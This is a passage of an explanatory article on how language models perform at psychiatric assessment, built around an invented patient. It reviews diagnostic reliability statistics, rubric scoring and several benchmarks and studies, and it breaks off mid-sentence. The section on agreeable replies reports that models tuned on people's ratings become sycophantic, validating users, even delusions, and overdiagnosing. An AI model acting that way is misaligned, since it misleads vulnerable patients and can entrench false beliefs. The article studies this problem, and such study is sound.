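# Language-model advice in psychiatry: why it may fall short and what clinical experience adds

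## Psychiatric consultations and how models are tested

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces written replies. A chatbot is a product that runs on one. People now ask chatbots about their mental health, and researchers have had language models interview mock patients and draft psychiatric assessments. Clinicians and researchers disagree about whether the models do worse in psychiatry than in other branches of medicine, and whether years of seeing patients give a psychiatrist something the models lack. Both questions depend on what happens in a psychiatric consultation, where a clinician takes a history, assesses the patient's mental state and the risk of harm, and proposes a diagnosis and a plan.

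### One consultation, step by step

Dennis, an invented patient, is a 44-year-old bus driver who tells a psychiatrist that he has felt low for three months. The psychiatrist first asks when the low mood began, how he sleeps and eats, whether he has dropped the things he used to enjoy, and whether he is still driving. The American Psychiatric Association's *Practice Guidelines for the Psychiatric Evaluation of Adults, Third Edition* recommend that a first evaluation cover mood, anxiety, thinking, perception and cognition, along with past trauma and earlier psychiatric diagnoses. SMI Adviser, a clinical knowledge base, lists substance use, risk of aggression, cultural factors and physical health among the guidelines' other topics. So the psychiatrist also asks about Dennis's drinking, and whether he has ever had a week or two of unusual energy and little need for sleep. Such a period would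 point towards bipolar disorder, in which low periods alternate with periods of elevated mood.

Dennis may not volunteer a usable history. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) point out that illness can distort what a patient reports, and that patients often don't see why an earlier failed treatment or a medical condition matters. They also note that an interviewer who presses too hard risks losing the patient's trust, while one who mostly offers validation may never reach a diagnosis.

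While Dennis talks, the psychiatrist also conducts the mental status examination, a structured description of his appearance, behaviour, speech, mood, thought, perception, cognition and insight. StatPearls' *Mental Status Examination* (2024), a clinical reference article, traces the format to psychiatrist Adolf Meyer's 1918 outline and describes it as historically the psychiatrist's version of the physical examination. The psychiatrist writes down Dennis's account of his mood word for word, asks whether he hears or sees things that others do not, and may test his concentration by having him count back from 100 in sevens. By watching and listening, the psychiatrist also assesses his grooming, posture, gait, speed and volume of speech, and affect, which is the emotion the clinician observes, as opposed to the mood the patient reports.

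A patient's answers can conflict with what the clinician observes. A patient may answer "great" while crying, or deny hearing voices while talking to someone who is not there. The wording of questions also matters. StatPearls advises against asking "Are you paranoid?" and suggests asking whether the patient worries that someone has been following him. Suppose Dennis insists he is only tired, but speaks slowly and quietly and takes a long time to sit down. Slowed movement fits depression, but it also fits a neurocognitive disorder such as dementia, and a stiff, shuffling walk would raise the possibility of Parkinson's disease.

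The psychiatrist therefore goes through Dennis's physical symptoms organ by organ and checks which medicines he takes. Delirium, an acute confusion that a medical illness can cause, is easy to mistake for a primary psychiatric illness, and drugs, head injuries or abnormal blood sugar can also change how a person behaves. A physical examination, blood tests or a scan may reveal such a cause, but they cannot confirm that Dennis has depression. Most other psychiatric diagnoses have no confirming laboratory test either. *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* contrasts this with other areas of medicine, where diagnostic criteria often rest on biological markers or imaging. Schmidgall and colleagues write that in general medicine, examination and laboratory results can later supplement the information from the interview, whereas in psychiatry the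 diagnostic information is about as good as the conversation that produced it.

The psychiatrist next assesses risk by asking Dennis directly about suicide, distinguishing a passive wish to be dead from active thoughts of killing himself, and then asks whether he has a plan and intends to act on it. If a patient has suicidal ideas, the guidelines summarised in *APA Updates Guidelines on Psychiatric Evaluation in Adults* (Armstrong, 2016) also call for assessing access to the means, motives for suicide, reasons for living, the quality of the relationship with the clinician, and suicidal behaviour among blood relatives. Dennis says he sometimes hopes not to wake up but has no plan. Patients can be reluctant to disclose a plan, so the psychiatrist has to decide how far to rely on his answer and how soon Dennis needs care.

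The differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain all this. For Dennis, major depressive disorder would probably come first, with bipolar disorder, alcohol use disorder, an anxiety disorder and physical illness below it until his answers or test results rule them out. He may have more than one of these conditions. The plan sets out treatment, which Dennis should help choose. It also covers any outstanding tests, what he should do if the suicidal thoughts grow stronger, and a date to return. Because he drives a bus, the plan must also address whether a new medicine will make him drowsy.

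### How far psychiatrists agree

If another psychiatrist saw Dennis next week, would he get the same diagnosis? Researchers usually answer questions like this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients. Each diagnoses depression in 30, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they had diagnosed at random at those rates, both would have said "depression" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of cases and "not depression" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Raw agreement makes raters look more reliable than kappa does, especially for rare conditions. Two raters who each assign a diagnosis at random to 5 patients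 in 100 will agree about 90% of the time.

From these numbers, A and B must both have diagnosed depression in 20 patients and both ruled it out in 60. Of the 30 patients A considers depressed, B agrees about 20 (67%) and does not diagnose depression in the other 10. Of the 70 A does not consider depressed, B diagnoses depression in 10 (14%). The difference between these two proportions, before rounding, is again 0.52 (this method gives the same result when both raters use the diagnosis equally often).

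Figures from ordinary clinical interviews come from the field trials for DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report results from eleven academic centres. Two clinicians, whom the researchers assigned at random and who did not know any earlier diagnosis, interviewed each patient separately in their usual way. The design allowed between four hours and two weeks from one interview to the other, and kept in patients with several disorders or an unclear picture. The adult results include these:

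| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | Trial's own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68–0.88 | very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59–0.75 | very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45–0.67 | good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34–0.59 | good |
| Alcohol use disorder (one site) | 0.40 | 0.27–0.54 | good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20–0.35 | questionable |
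| Generalised anxiety disorder (one site) | 0.20 | 0.02–0.36 | questionable |

Depression, the most likely diagnosis for Dennis, is near the bottom. Overlap between disorders explains some of the disagreement. One clinician may diagnose a patient with PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD, so they agree only on PTSD. Agreement also varied by site. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas site in San Antonio. The labels are also generous by older standards, since in the 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss accepted only values above 0.7 as satisfactory.

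Clinicians do not always agree more on physical diagnoses than on psychiatric ones when the diagnosis depends on what they see or feel. In studies that also had clinicians examine the same patient separately, kappa ranged from 0.36 to 0.60 for anaemia judged by looking at the lining of the eyelid, and from 0.39 to 0.43 for children's skin and soft-tissue infections. A blood count can resolve a disagreement about anaemia, but no comparable test could resolve one about Dennis.

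Other reviews give higher figures for psychiatry. Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025), in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*, pooled 93 studies and found kappas from 0.60 for PTSD to 0.73 for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A meta-analysis by Weiyi Xie and colleagues, described in HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026), put standardised interviews at 0.69 across 46 studies. Much of the difference probably comes from study design. A fixed list of questions removes variation in what clinicians ask, and when two raters judge the same recorded interview, both hear the same answers. The field trials allowed both kinds of variation, as everyday practice does. The ranking of the disorders is less certain than the overall level of agreement. PTSD is last in the review by Di Forti and colleagues but near the top in the field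 trials, where its figure came from two veterans' sites.

Doctors still disagree when they all have the same information. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to each diagnose two of nine written cases. Agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa and allows for many raters. Two doctors with the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. For bipolar disorder, 94% chose the diagnosis the researchers had set. But for one case that met the criteria for schizophrenia, 37% chose schizophrenia and 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder.

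Psychiatrists can disagree about a diagnosis, which complicates any test of a language model. A test needs a reference standard, meaning the answer, label or expert judgement against which examiners score a response. If the standard is one psychiatrist's diagnosis of depression, a model that gives a different diagnosis may be wrong, or it may have given the same diagnosis as another psychiatrist would.

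### Four kinds of test

Examination questions are the simplest test. The model reads a short question, picks from a list of options, and scores a point if its choice matches the answer key. Many early medical tests of language models took this form. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *MedRealMM* that such tests measure medical knowledge but do not evaluate the exchange between patient and doctor.

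In tests that use written cases, the model receives a fuller description and must give a diagnosis, a judgement of risk or a plan, which examiners compare with a reference diagnosis or with experts' views. The material can be ambiguous, as the schizophrenia case was, but the writer has already done the interview and the mental status examination. If Dennis became a written case, the text would include the words "slow, quiet speech", and the model would not have to notice how he spoke. Boberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study of doctors, who could not observe the patient's affect or ask what a symptom had been like.

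In rubric-scored tests the model writes a free reply, and a grader checks it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that clinicians have written or checked. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, works this way, and so does MedRealMM, which draws on real consultations at a Chinese internet hospital. Criteria for desirable behaviour carry positive weights and criteria for harmful behaviour carry negative ones. Zhou and colleagues score each reply as follows:

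score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met, negative ones included) / (sum of all positive weights), clipped to the range 0 to 1

Clipping means that a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1. For example, Dennis might describe his low mood to a chatbot whose reply is scored with a rubric. The rubric gives 10 points for asking about suicidal thoughts, 8 for asking about past periods of high energy and 6 for suggesting a check for physical causes, and it subtracts 12 for telling him to stop a prescribed medicine. A reply that asks about suicidal thoughts and high energy earns 18 of a possible 24 points, or 0.75. If it also tells him to stop his medicine, it drops to 6 points, or 0.25. A reply that suggests the physical check but tells him to stop his medicine gets −6 points, which is clipped to 0. An empty reply would also get 0, so a useless reply and a dangerous one can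 have the same score.

Published accounts of HealthBench differ on when negative scores are raised to zero. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) applies this rule to each reply's score, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) applies it only to the average, so a single conversation can score below zero. Two replies scoring 0.75 and −0.25 average 0.375 under the first method and 0.25 under the second.

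Scores also depend on who grades the replies. Another language model usually decides whether a reply meets each criterion. Zhou and colleagues had three models and a panel of physicians grade the same replies to 200 cases. The models gave average marks between 49% and 53%, while the physicians gave an average of 59%, mostly because they gave credit more readily for the positive criteria.

Encounters with standardised patients come closest to a real consultation. A standardised patient is a person or program that plays a patient from a fixed case description; medical schools have long used actors to train and examine students. Schmidgall and colleagues had 32 psychiatrists play patients in 120 typed conversations with two versions of a language model. The psychiatrists held back the facts that mattered most for the diagnosis until they judged, turn by turn, that the model had built some rapport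 and asked the right questions. An actor playing Dennis might admit to the drinking only at that point. At the end of each conversation, the model submitted a ranked differential diagnosis and a plan, and 15 other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which version had produced them.

A single reply can also lose points on a rubric if it leaves out an important question. In an encounter, the patient answers what the model asks, so a model that never asks that question may also miss the diagnosis. Such encounters are slow, so researchers often have a program play the patient, which is less realistic. Zhou and colleagues doubt that simulators reproduce the fragmented and inconsistent way real patients write. When human actors type their answers, the model still can't see the patient's face or walk, or hear the patient's voice.

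### The specialty gap and the clinician gap

A low score in psychiatry can indicate a specialty gap or a clinician gap. A specialty gap is a difference between a model's performance in psychiatry and in other specialties, measured the same way. A clinician gap is a difference between the model's performance and that of clinicians on the same psychiatric task.

Suppose a model scores 55 in cardiology and 40 in psychiatry, and psychiatrists who answer the same psychiatric cases also score 40. The model has a specialty gap of 15 points but no clinician gap, and the psychiatric cases may be harder, or their rubric stricter, for everyone. If the model instead scores 55 in both fields while psychiatrists score 70, it has no specialty gap but a clinician gap of 15 points, and a patient would do better to see a psychiatrist. Zhou and colleagues found something close to each pattern. In psychiatry,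 all the models and the hospital's own physicians scored 40 or below, well under the leading model's usual 51 to 58. In traditional Chinese medicine, the leading models did about as well as in other specialties, but the physicians beat the best of them by 14 points.

A test that reports only models' scores by specialty cannot show whether patients would get better advice from a clinician. The gap between models and clinicians also depends on who the clinicians are and how much time they have. Comparing a model with a psychiatrist who has an hour is a very different test from comparing it with a doctor who is answering messages between appointments.

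## Why psychiatry may be harder for language models

Many people who consider psychiatry hard for language models work in the field. Hassan and Ahmed, trainee psychiatrists in Norwich, argue in *Fluency without understanding* (2026) that people take fluent language as a sign of competence. They consider this especially risky in mental healthcare, where language is the main tool and a layperson can seldom spot an error, and they would limit models to supervised tasks such as transcription and summarising. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care doctors that grew out of ward rounds at Massachusetts General Hospital, stresses that psychiatric disorders overlap and that clinical experience usually helps in assessing them. In one of its examples, a new mother with risk factors for suicide could not sleep and had thoughts of harming her baby. ChatGPT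 advised better sleep habits, social support, a "safety assessment" and patience, but did not mention postpartum depression, psychosis or urgent psychiatric care. Its advice on a simpler case had been reasonable.

Professionals disagree about the use of AI in mental health care. In *Legislation Required to Prohibit Artificial Intelligence (AI) Therapy* (2026), the College of Psychiatrists of Ireland and the Irish associations for psychotherapists and psychologists call for a legal ban on AI therapy, though their position does not cover diagnosis. When the American Psychiatric Association surveyed its members for *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), 40% considered AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional approaches, 38% thought AI would make professionals more effective, and 23% were uncertain.

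Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), who build psychiatric tests for language models, argue in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* that mental healthcare often lacks the clear right and wrong answers that cardiology, radiology or pathology can supply for training and testing a model. These researchers and other critics describe five mechanisms, any of which could cause errors even in a model that knows the diagnostic manual by heart.

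### The interview as the main instrument

Suppose a chatbot never asks Dennis, the bus driver, whether he has had a week or two of unusual energy. He has, but he doesn't mention it because he remembers it as a good fortnight. The chatbot therefore ranks depression first and bipolar disorder well below it, and suggests that he ask his doctor about an antidepressant, which can set off mania in someone with bipolar disorder. The missing question has affected the history, the diagnosis and the plan, and no later test would reveal that fortnight.

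Even the model that Schmidgall and colleagues trained specifically for psychiatric interviewing missed at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated interviews.

The best evidence of how much this can matter comes from general medicine. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,300 online participants. Each read scenarios that doctors had written, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and had to say what the condition might be and whether to see a GP or go to hospital. One group consulted a language model, while the control group used their usual methods, such as an online search or their own judgement. The language-model group made no better decisions than the control group. The same models did well on standard tests without a human user, but accuracy fell when members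 of the public had to supply the facts.

The researchers found that participants often did not know which details the model needed. Slight changes in how they worded a question also produced very different answers, and the replies mixed good and bad advice, which participants struggled to tell apart. These participants were not ill, and they had the facts in writing. Dennis would have to work from memory, in a low mood, and decide for himself what was relevant. It is reasonable to expect a larger loss in psychiatry, but the trial did not test that.

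A poor history can mislead in any specialty. Doctors diagnose migraine, for instance, mostly by asking about symptoms. But psychiatry has little other evidence to correct the resulting errors. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported in 2026 that most of the models in its test of general clinical reasoning became more accurate when they received laboratory results and imaging as well as text. A typical psychiatric case has few such results to add.

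Voice and video would not help a model that fails to ask the right question. Training might help, and so might longer contact, since a model that spoke to Dennis again the following week could return to what it had missed. A developer could also prevent a chatbot from suggesting any diagnosis until it had covered a fixed list of topics. This would catch predictable omissions, but not a failure to ask about something specific to the patient's story.

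### Accounts that illness distorts

Psychiatric illness can make a patient's answers misleading, even when the questions are good. Someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever and describe three hours' sleep as a sign of efficiency. Someone who believes his neighbours are plotting against him may suspect the interviewer as well, and say as little as possible. Depression can lead a person to describe an ordinary working life as one long failure. A model that takes such statements at face value and matches them to diagnostic criteria will be working from the wrong facts. A psychiatrist can make the same mistake, but can also ask again in different words, read the old notes or telephone a relative.

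*MentalBench* (2026) tests a mild form of this problem. Its developers worked with a psychiatrist to turn the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a network of explicit rules, then used it to generate 24,750 fictional cases. Some cases read like a medical chart and set out everything the diagnosis requires in order. Others are told in the patient's own colloquial voice, with some symptoms played up and others left out. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) scored an average of 10.6 percentage points lower on the patients' accounts than on the charts. The drop was only 3.7 points for larger models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94% on the charts and 90% on the patients' accounts.

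So larger models handle vague accounts quite well. The steepest falls came in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and in schizophrenia and related disorders. Loss of insight is common in schizophrenia, but the developers offer another explanation, that earlier research on models has neglected several of these conditions. The cases are also limited as evidence about distortion, because experts checked that each patient's account still contained enough for the right diagnosis, whereas a real patient may deny the one symptom that would settle it.

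*Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) used first-person accounts to compare how well models and mental health professionals diagnose personality disorders. The best models scored higher on average than the professionals. Models identified 97.9% of the cases of borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships, while professionals identified 66.7%. But the models overdiagnosed it. The published scores imply that more than a quarter of their borderline diagnoses were wrong, compared with almost none of the professionals'. For narcissistic personality disorder, the models identified 1.5% of cases and the professionals 14%. One possible reason is that people with borderline personality disorder often describe their distress much as a textbook would, while few people write that they feel entitled or lack empathy. If so, relying on written accounts hindered the professionals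 nearly as much as the models.

Patients in other specialties also give unreliable histories. People understate their drinking to liver specialists, and patients with delirium may not know what day it is. The problem is worse in psychiatry because the illness often affects the judgement that the patient's account depends on. Longer contact would help, as would access to records or a family member if the patient agreed. Voice recordings might reveal the rapid, hard-to-interrupt speech of mania. Training has already made models better at interpreting muddled accounts, but it can't supply facts that the patient withholds.

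### What text leaves out

When Dennis types "just tired", the chatbot misses what a clinician in the room could notice, such as how slowly he sits down, the long pause before he answers the question about suicide, or the smell of alcohol on him at ten in the morning. If a patient types "great" while crying, the chatbot receives only the word, with no sign that it may be untrue.

Direct evidence that psychiatry is harder for language models is weak. Hassan and Ahmed argue that models miss non-verbal signs that often signal a crisis, but their article is an opinion piece with no new data. Lin (2026) provides some indirect evidence in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*. Lin had 11 openly available models read transcripts of 189 interviews and rate each participant's depression. Lin combined the models with different instructions and scoring methods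 to create 880 "raters", then compared their ratings with participants' scores on a self-report questionnaire. The average rating from 330 of these raters accounted for 53% of the variation in the questionnaire scores.

Words alone therefore carry much information about depression, or at least about how people rate their own depression. It is hard to know how much of the remainder is due to the missing voice and face, because the questionnaire also leaves them out. A cleaner test would give the same model the same interviews with and without audio and video, and use a clinician's assessment as the reference standard.

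Another of Lin's findings does suggest that transcripts can mislead. Raters flagged talkative participants more often than those participants' questionnaire scores would predict. Clinicians, however, look for sparse, slow speech as a possible sign of depression. Lin does not identify the cause, but a talkative person gives a model more sentences in which to find symptoms.

Other doctors rely on observation too. A neurologist watches a patient walk, and a paediatrician can often tell from the doorway that a child is seriously ill. But in psychiatry these observations are part of the diagnosis, and a scan will rarely replace them. Technology could restore much of what text omits. Audio would give a model the speed and volume of Dennis's speech and the length of his pauses, and video would add his face, his grooming and, with a well-placed camera, his walk, but neither would convey the smell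 of alcohol. A psychiatrist on the telephone can't see or smell the patient either, so some of this handicap comes from the medium rather than the model.

A model given audio and video of a patient would still have to interpret them correctly. For example, a patient's face may be still on a video call only because they dislike being on camera.

### Several defensible answers

One psychiatrist might start Dennis on an antidepressant today, while another might see him again in a week before deciding, and both could defend their choice. If a chatbot recommends one of these options as though it were the only reasonable choice, Dennis has no way of knowing that a competent doctor might have chosen the other, and a clinician who uses the chatbot may stop considering the alternative.

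Lamparth and colleagues built their dataset, MENTAT, partly to capture such decisions. Practising American psychiatric clinicians wrote 203 questions, each with five possible answers, without any help from language models. The questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring have one correct answer. Those on triage (how urgent a case is and where the patient should go) and documentation are deliberately ambiguous. For these, eight clinicians rated how valid each option was from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted the ratings into preferences using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking items from pairwise comparisons:

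P(option i preferred to option j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Here β is an option's strength, which the researchers estimate from the ratings. Their full version also adjusts for how lenient each clinician is and how sharply each separates the options. An option's overall share of preference is its e^β divided by the sum of e^β for all five options.

Suppose the options for a triage question about Dennis have strengths of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. The first beats the second in 62% of comparisons, and their overall shares are 43% and 26%. A model that picks the second has chosen an answer that experts prefer to the leading one 38% of the time. Simple accuracy still counts it as wrong, and simple accuracy is what the main results report:

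| Task | Average of 21 models | OpenAI and Anthropic models only |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Treatment | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Monitoring | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Triage | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Documentation | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Guessing would score 0.20. Stanford AI Lab describes the same pattern in an earlier round, where 15 models did well on diagnosis and treatment but much worse on triage and documentation.

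The drop is large, but part of it probably reflects disagreement among the experts. Clinicians would also miss the top answer on some ambiguous questions, and none were tested, so the comparison cannot show whether the models do worse than clinicians. There are only 28 triage questions and 29 documentation questions, and some of the documentation questions are about American billing codes, which have little to do with clinical judgement. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic group includes o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and newer open models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 outperformed that group on the two ambiguous tasks.

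Another result is harder to explain by ambiguity. The researchers varied each patient's gender, age and ethnicity in questions where these should have made no difference. On monitoring questions, which have one correct answer, the models averaged 81% for male patients and 71% for female patients.

*MentalBench* avoids the problem of expert disagreement by using a DSM-5 rule as its reference standard. In some of its cases, the symptoms fit two disorders and the fact that would distinguish them is missing, so the correct response is to name both. Dennis's case is like this until someone asks about periods of high energy. In other cases, the distinguishing fact is present and only one diagnosis is right. The instructions allowed models to choose one or more answers. GPT-5.1 scored 22% when both diagnoses should have stayed open and 70% when one could be ruled out. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5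 scored 15% and 75%. These models tended to commit to one diagnosis too early. Open models usually made the opposite error, keeping both diagnoses even when the facts of the case ruled one out.

All the models did well on the settled cases when the developers told them to give exactly one answer. They could evidently apply the criteria but not gauge how much the evidence established. The test did not allow models to propose follow-up questions, which a psychiatrist would ask in an open case.

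Script concordance testing, an established method in medical education, measures how new information changes a judgement. Each question presents a short case, a working hypothesis and a new fact, and the test-taker judges whether the fact makes the hypothesis more likely, less likely or neither. For Dennis, the hypothesis might be major depression. Learning that he once spent a fortnight sleeping little and in high spirits should make it less likely, while learning that his brother also drives a bus should make no difference.

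Such tests usually give partial credit. If six of ten experts answer "less likely", three "much less likely" and one "unchanged", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points. Because a defensible minority answer still earns some credit, expert disagreement is a weaker explanation for a low score than it is with MENTAT.

The neurology resident Liam McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 of these questions from ten datasets and, in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 senior physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the final results for ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 63.9%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Models matched or beat students on several of the tests but fell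 short of senior residents and senior physicians. They chose the extreme answers too often, particularly the models tuned for step-by-step reasoning. The new fact was irrelevant in about 30% of questions, and McCoy told The Gateway (*Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*) that models treated such facts as significant around 90% of the time.

This is good evidence of overconfidence under uncertainty, but it is not specific to psychiatry. ICT&health's *Study* (2025) lists psychiatry among the specialties tested, alongside surgery, paediatrics and emergency medicine, and the published summaries do not give it a separate score. Doctors in any field can reasonably disagree, for example about whether to operate on a bad back or treat a slow-growing cancer. Psychiatry has more such decisions, and fewer of them are followed by a result that shows who was right.

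Among Lin's raters, the choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in depression scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%. Even among raters that ranked participants fairly well, two picked at random disagreed on whether the participant had passed the threshold for a positive screen in 40% of cases. Lin compares such a rater to a bathroom scale with its zero in the wrong place, which can rank people correctly by weight but give everyone the wrong figure. Reversing the order of the answer letters also changed the share of people flagged, typically by 21 percentage points. Yet each rater was consistent from one symptom to the next, so a clinic using only one would see little sign of a problem.

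Some of this can be fixed. When Lin reset each rater's threshold using 40 participants whose questionnaire scores were known, accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement halved to 20%. Developers could also train models on the spread of expert opinion, which Lamparth and colleagues suggest as one use for their preference data. Dennis might learn from such a model that most psychiatrists would treat now and a sizeable minority would wait, but he could not learn from it which group was right.

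### Prompt and agreeable replies

Developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that are complete, confident and friendly. A model can learn from this to answer at once and to side with the user. Psychiatric care often calls for a less welcome response, which for Dennis may be a further question, a fortnight's wait, or a polite refusal to accept that he is only tired. Hassan and Ahmed describe models as agreeable and reassuring by design, and warn of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or validate a user when it shouldn't. McCoy similarly attributes models' overconfidence in general medicine to tuning for confident, helpful answers.

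A model that is too ready to answer might also give too many diagnoses, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found this pattern. For *Integrating Expert Knowledge into Large Language Models Improves Performance*, they gave models written psychiatric cases and asked for the diagnoses. GPT-4o found 77.6% of the correct diagnoses (its sensitivity), but only 43.3% of the diagnoses it offered were correct (its positive predictive value), or roughly 13 wrong for every 10 right. The researchers then replaced the single open request with a fixed series of prompts that followed decision trees based on expert reasoning. The share of offered diagnoses that were correct rose to 65.3%, or about 5 wrong for every 10 right. Sensitivity fell to 71.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

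In a follow-up study, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma (2026) used 106 teaching cases to which the case authors had assigned a total of 163 diagnoses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, proposed 257 diagnoses, of which 133 were wrong. In a new prompt, Sarma then gave the model two of its diagnoses at a time and asked whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other. This check cut the wrong diagnoses to 79 and removed only three correct ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-pro proposed 183 diagnoses, of which 48 were wrong. The same check cut the wrong diagnoses to 40 but also removed nine correct ones.

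These studies establish that models overdiagnosed and that structure and newer models reduced the problem, but not that agreeable training caused it. A model that failed to apply the manual's exclusion rules would make the same errors, as many open models did in *MentalBench*. The prompts may also have contributed. In one of Sarma's cases, every model named at least one diagnosis when the correct answer was none. But the prompt said that the patient had one or more diagnoses, so their answers followed a false premise from the researcher. A patient who asks, "I'm bipolar, what should I take?" supplies a similar premise.

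The cases also contained more information than a clinician usually has, and the model could not question anyone. In a real conversation, a model with the same tendencies could do worse, because it might settle on a diagnosis before the facts against it came up.

Trying to please patients is a problem elsewhere in medicine too, such as when a GP prescribes antibiotics for a cold. It does more harm in psychiatry because the belief a patient wants confirmed may itself be a symptom, and a chatbot that validates a delusion can strengthen it. Overdiagnosis is also particularly harmful in psychiatry. No test result could overturn a wrong diagnosis of bipolar disorder, so it could stay in Dennis's records for years and lead to prescriptions for medicines he doesn't need.

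Training helped create this habit, so different training should be able to change it. The model in the study by Schmidgall and colleagues took a median of 8 turns per interview before its training in simulation and 60 afterwards. But it is hard to know what to reward. Hassan and Ahmed point out that a programming error tends to show up quickly, while the consequences of bad mental-health advice may stay hidden for a long time. To train a model to wait when waiting is right, a developer needs someone to judge when that is, and psychiatrists will not always agree. Following patients for months would provide better feedback, because the developer could learn whether Dennis recovered. But months with a chatbot that still agreed with him too easily could make it harder for anyone to change his mind.

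## Why language models may suit psychiatry

Psychiatry's reliance on conversation can also be an argument for language models. A cardiologist needs to listen to Dennis's heart and see a tracing of it, which Dennis can't type into a chatbot. A psychiatrist mostly needs to know how he sleeps, what he drinks and whether he wants to go on living, and Dennis can type nearly all of that. The treatment may be a conversation too. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) call conversation the primary tool of psychotherapy and suggest that chatbots could take over some of the work where there are too few professionals. They cite an experiment in which therapists tried to tell transcripts of human therapy from transcripts of chatbot sessions and were right 53.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

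That result is about style, and a transcript can read well even if the therapist has overlooked a past manic episode. The case for language models therefore also depends on their knowledge of psychiatry, what people will tell them, who can access them, and whether their users get better.

### Knowledge of psychiatry

Much of the early evidence comes from examination questions. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) gave three OpenAI models 150 multiple-choice questions from a book that American psychiatrists use to prepare for board certification. On the first attempt, GPT-3.5 (2022) answered 58.0% correctly, GPT-4 (2023) 84.0%, and GPT-4o (2024) 87.3%. Random guessing would score 20%. All three models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly useful as a record of how early models acquired textbook knowledge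 of psychiatry.

The researchers also asked each model to rate its chances before it answered, but the ratings did not predict accuracy. Asking every question ten times, with the model's earlier answers listed in the prompt, was more informative. GPT-4 never changed its answer on 90% of the questions it had got right and 25% of those it had got wrong. These figures imply that its answers were right about 95% of the time when it never changed them and about 41% of the time when it did. A chatbot that ran Dennis's question several times in the background could warn him when its answer was unreliable, though it would miss any error the model made every time.

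Armitage (2025), in *Performance of leading large language models in MRCPsych-style examination questions*, tested four models on 21 sample questions from the written papers that British trainees sit for membership of the Royal College of Psychiatrists. In January 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 19 correctly, while OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and xAI's Grok-2 each answered 18. The test was very small, and newer models have since replaced these four. But the questions are behind a members' portal, so they are less likely to have been in the models' training data than the questions in Hanss and colleagues' book, which has been online since 2020. All four models' wrong answers were worded as confidently as their right ones.

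*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, uses 5,188 items from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks. It tested 15 models on 11 tasks, which range from multiple-choice questions to treatment plans and cases that unfold over time. GPT-5 had the highest average, 84.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 83.7%. Both are newer models, from 2025, and both scored 96% on the unfolding cases. They did far worse when they had to label each case with its specific disorders. GPT-5 gave exactly the right set in 45% of cases, and no model did better.

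This is a harsh way to score, because a case can have several diagnoses. Suppose the casebook gives Dennis both major depressive disorder and alcohol use disorder, and a model names only depression. It scores nothing if the whole set must match. The researchers also calculated F1, which gives partial credit:

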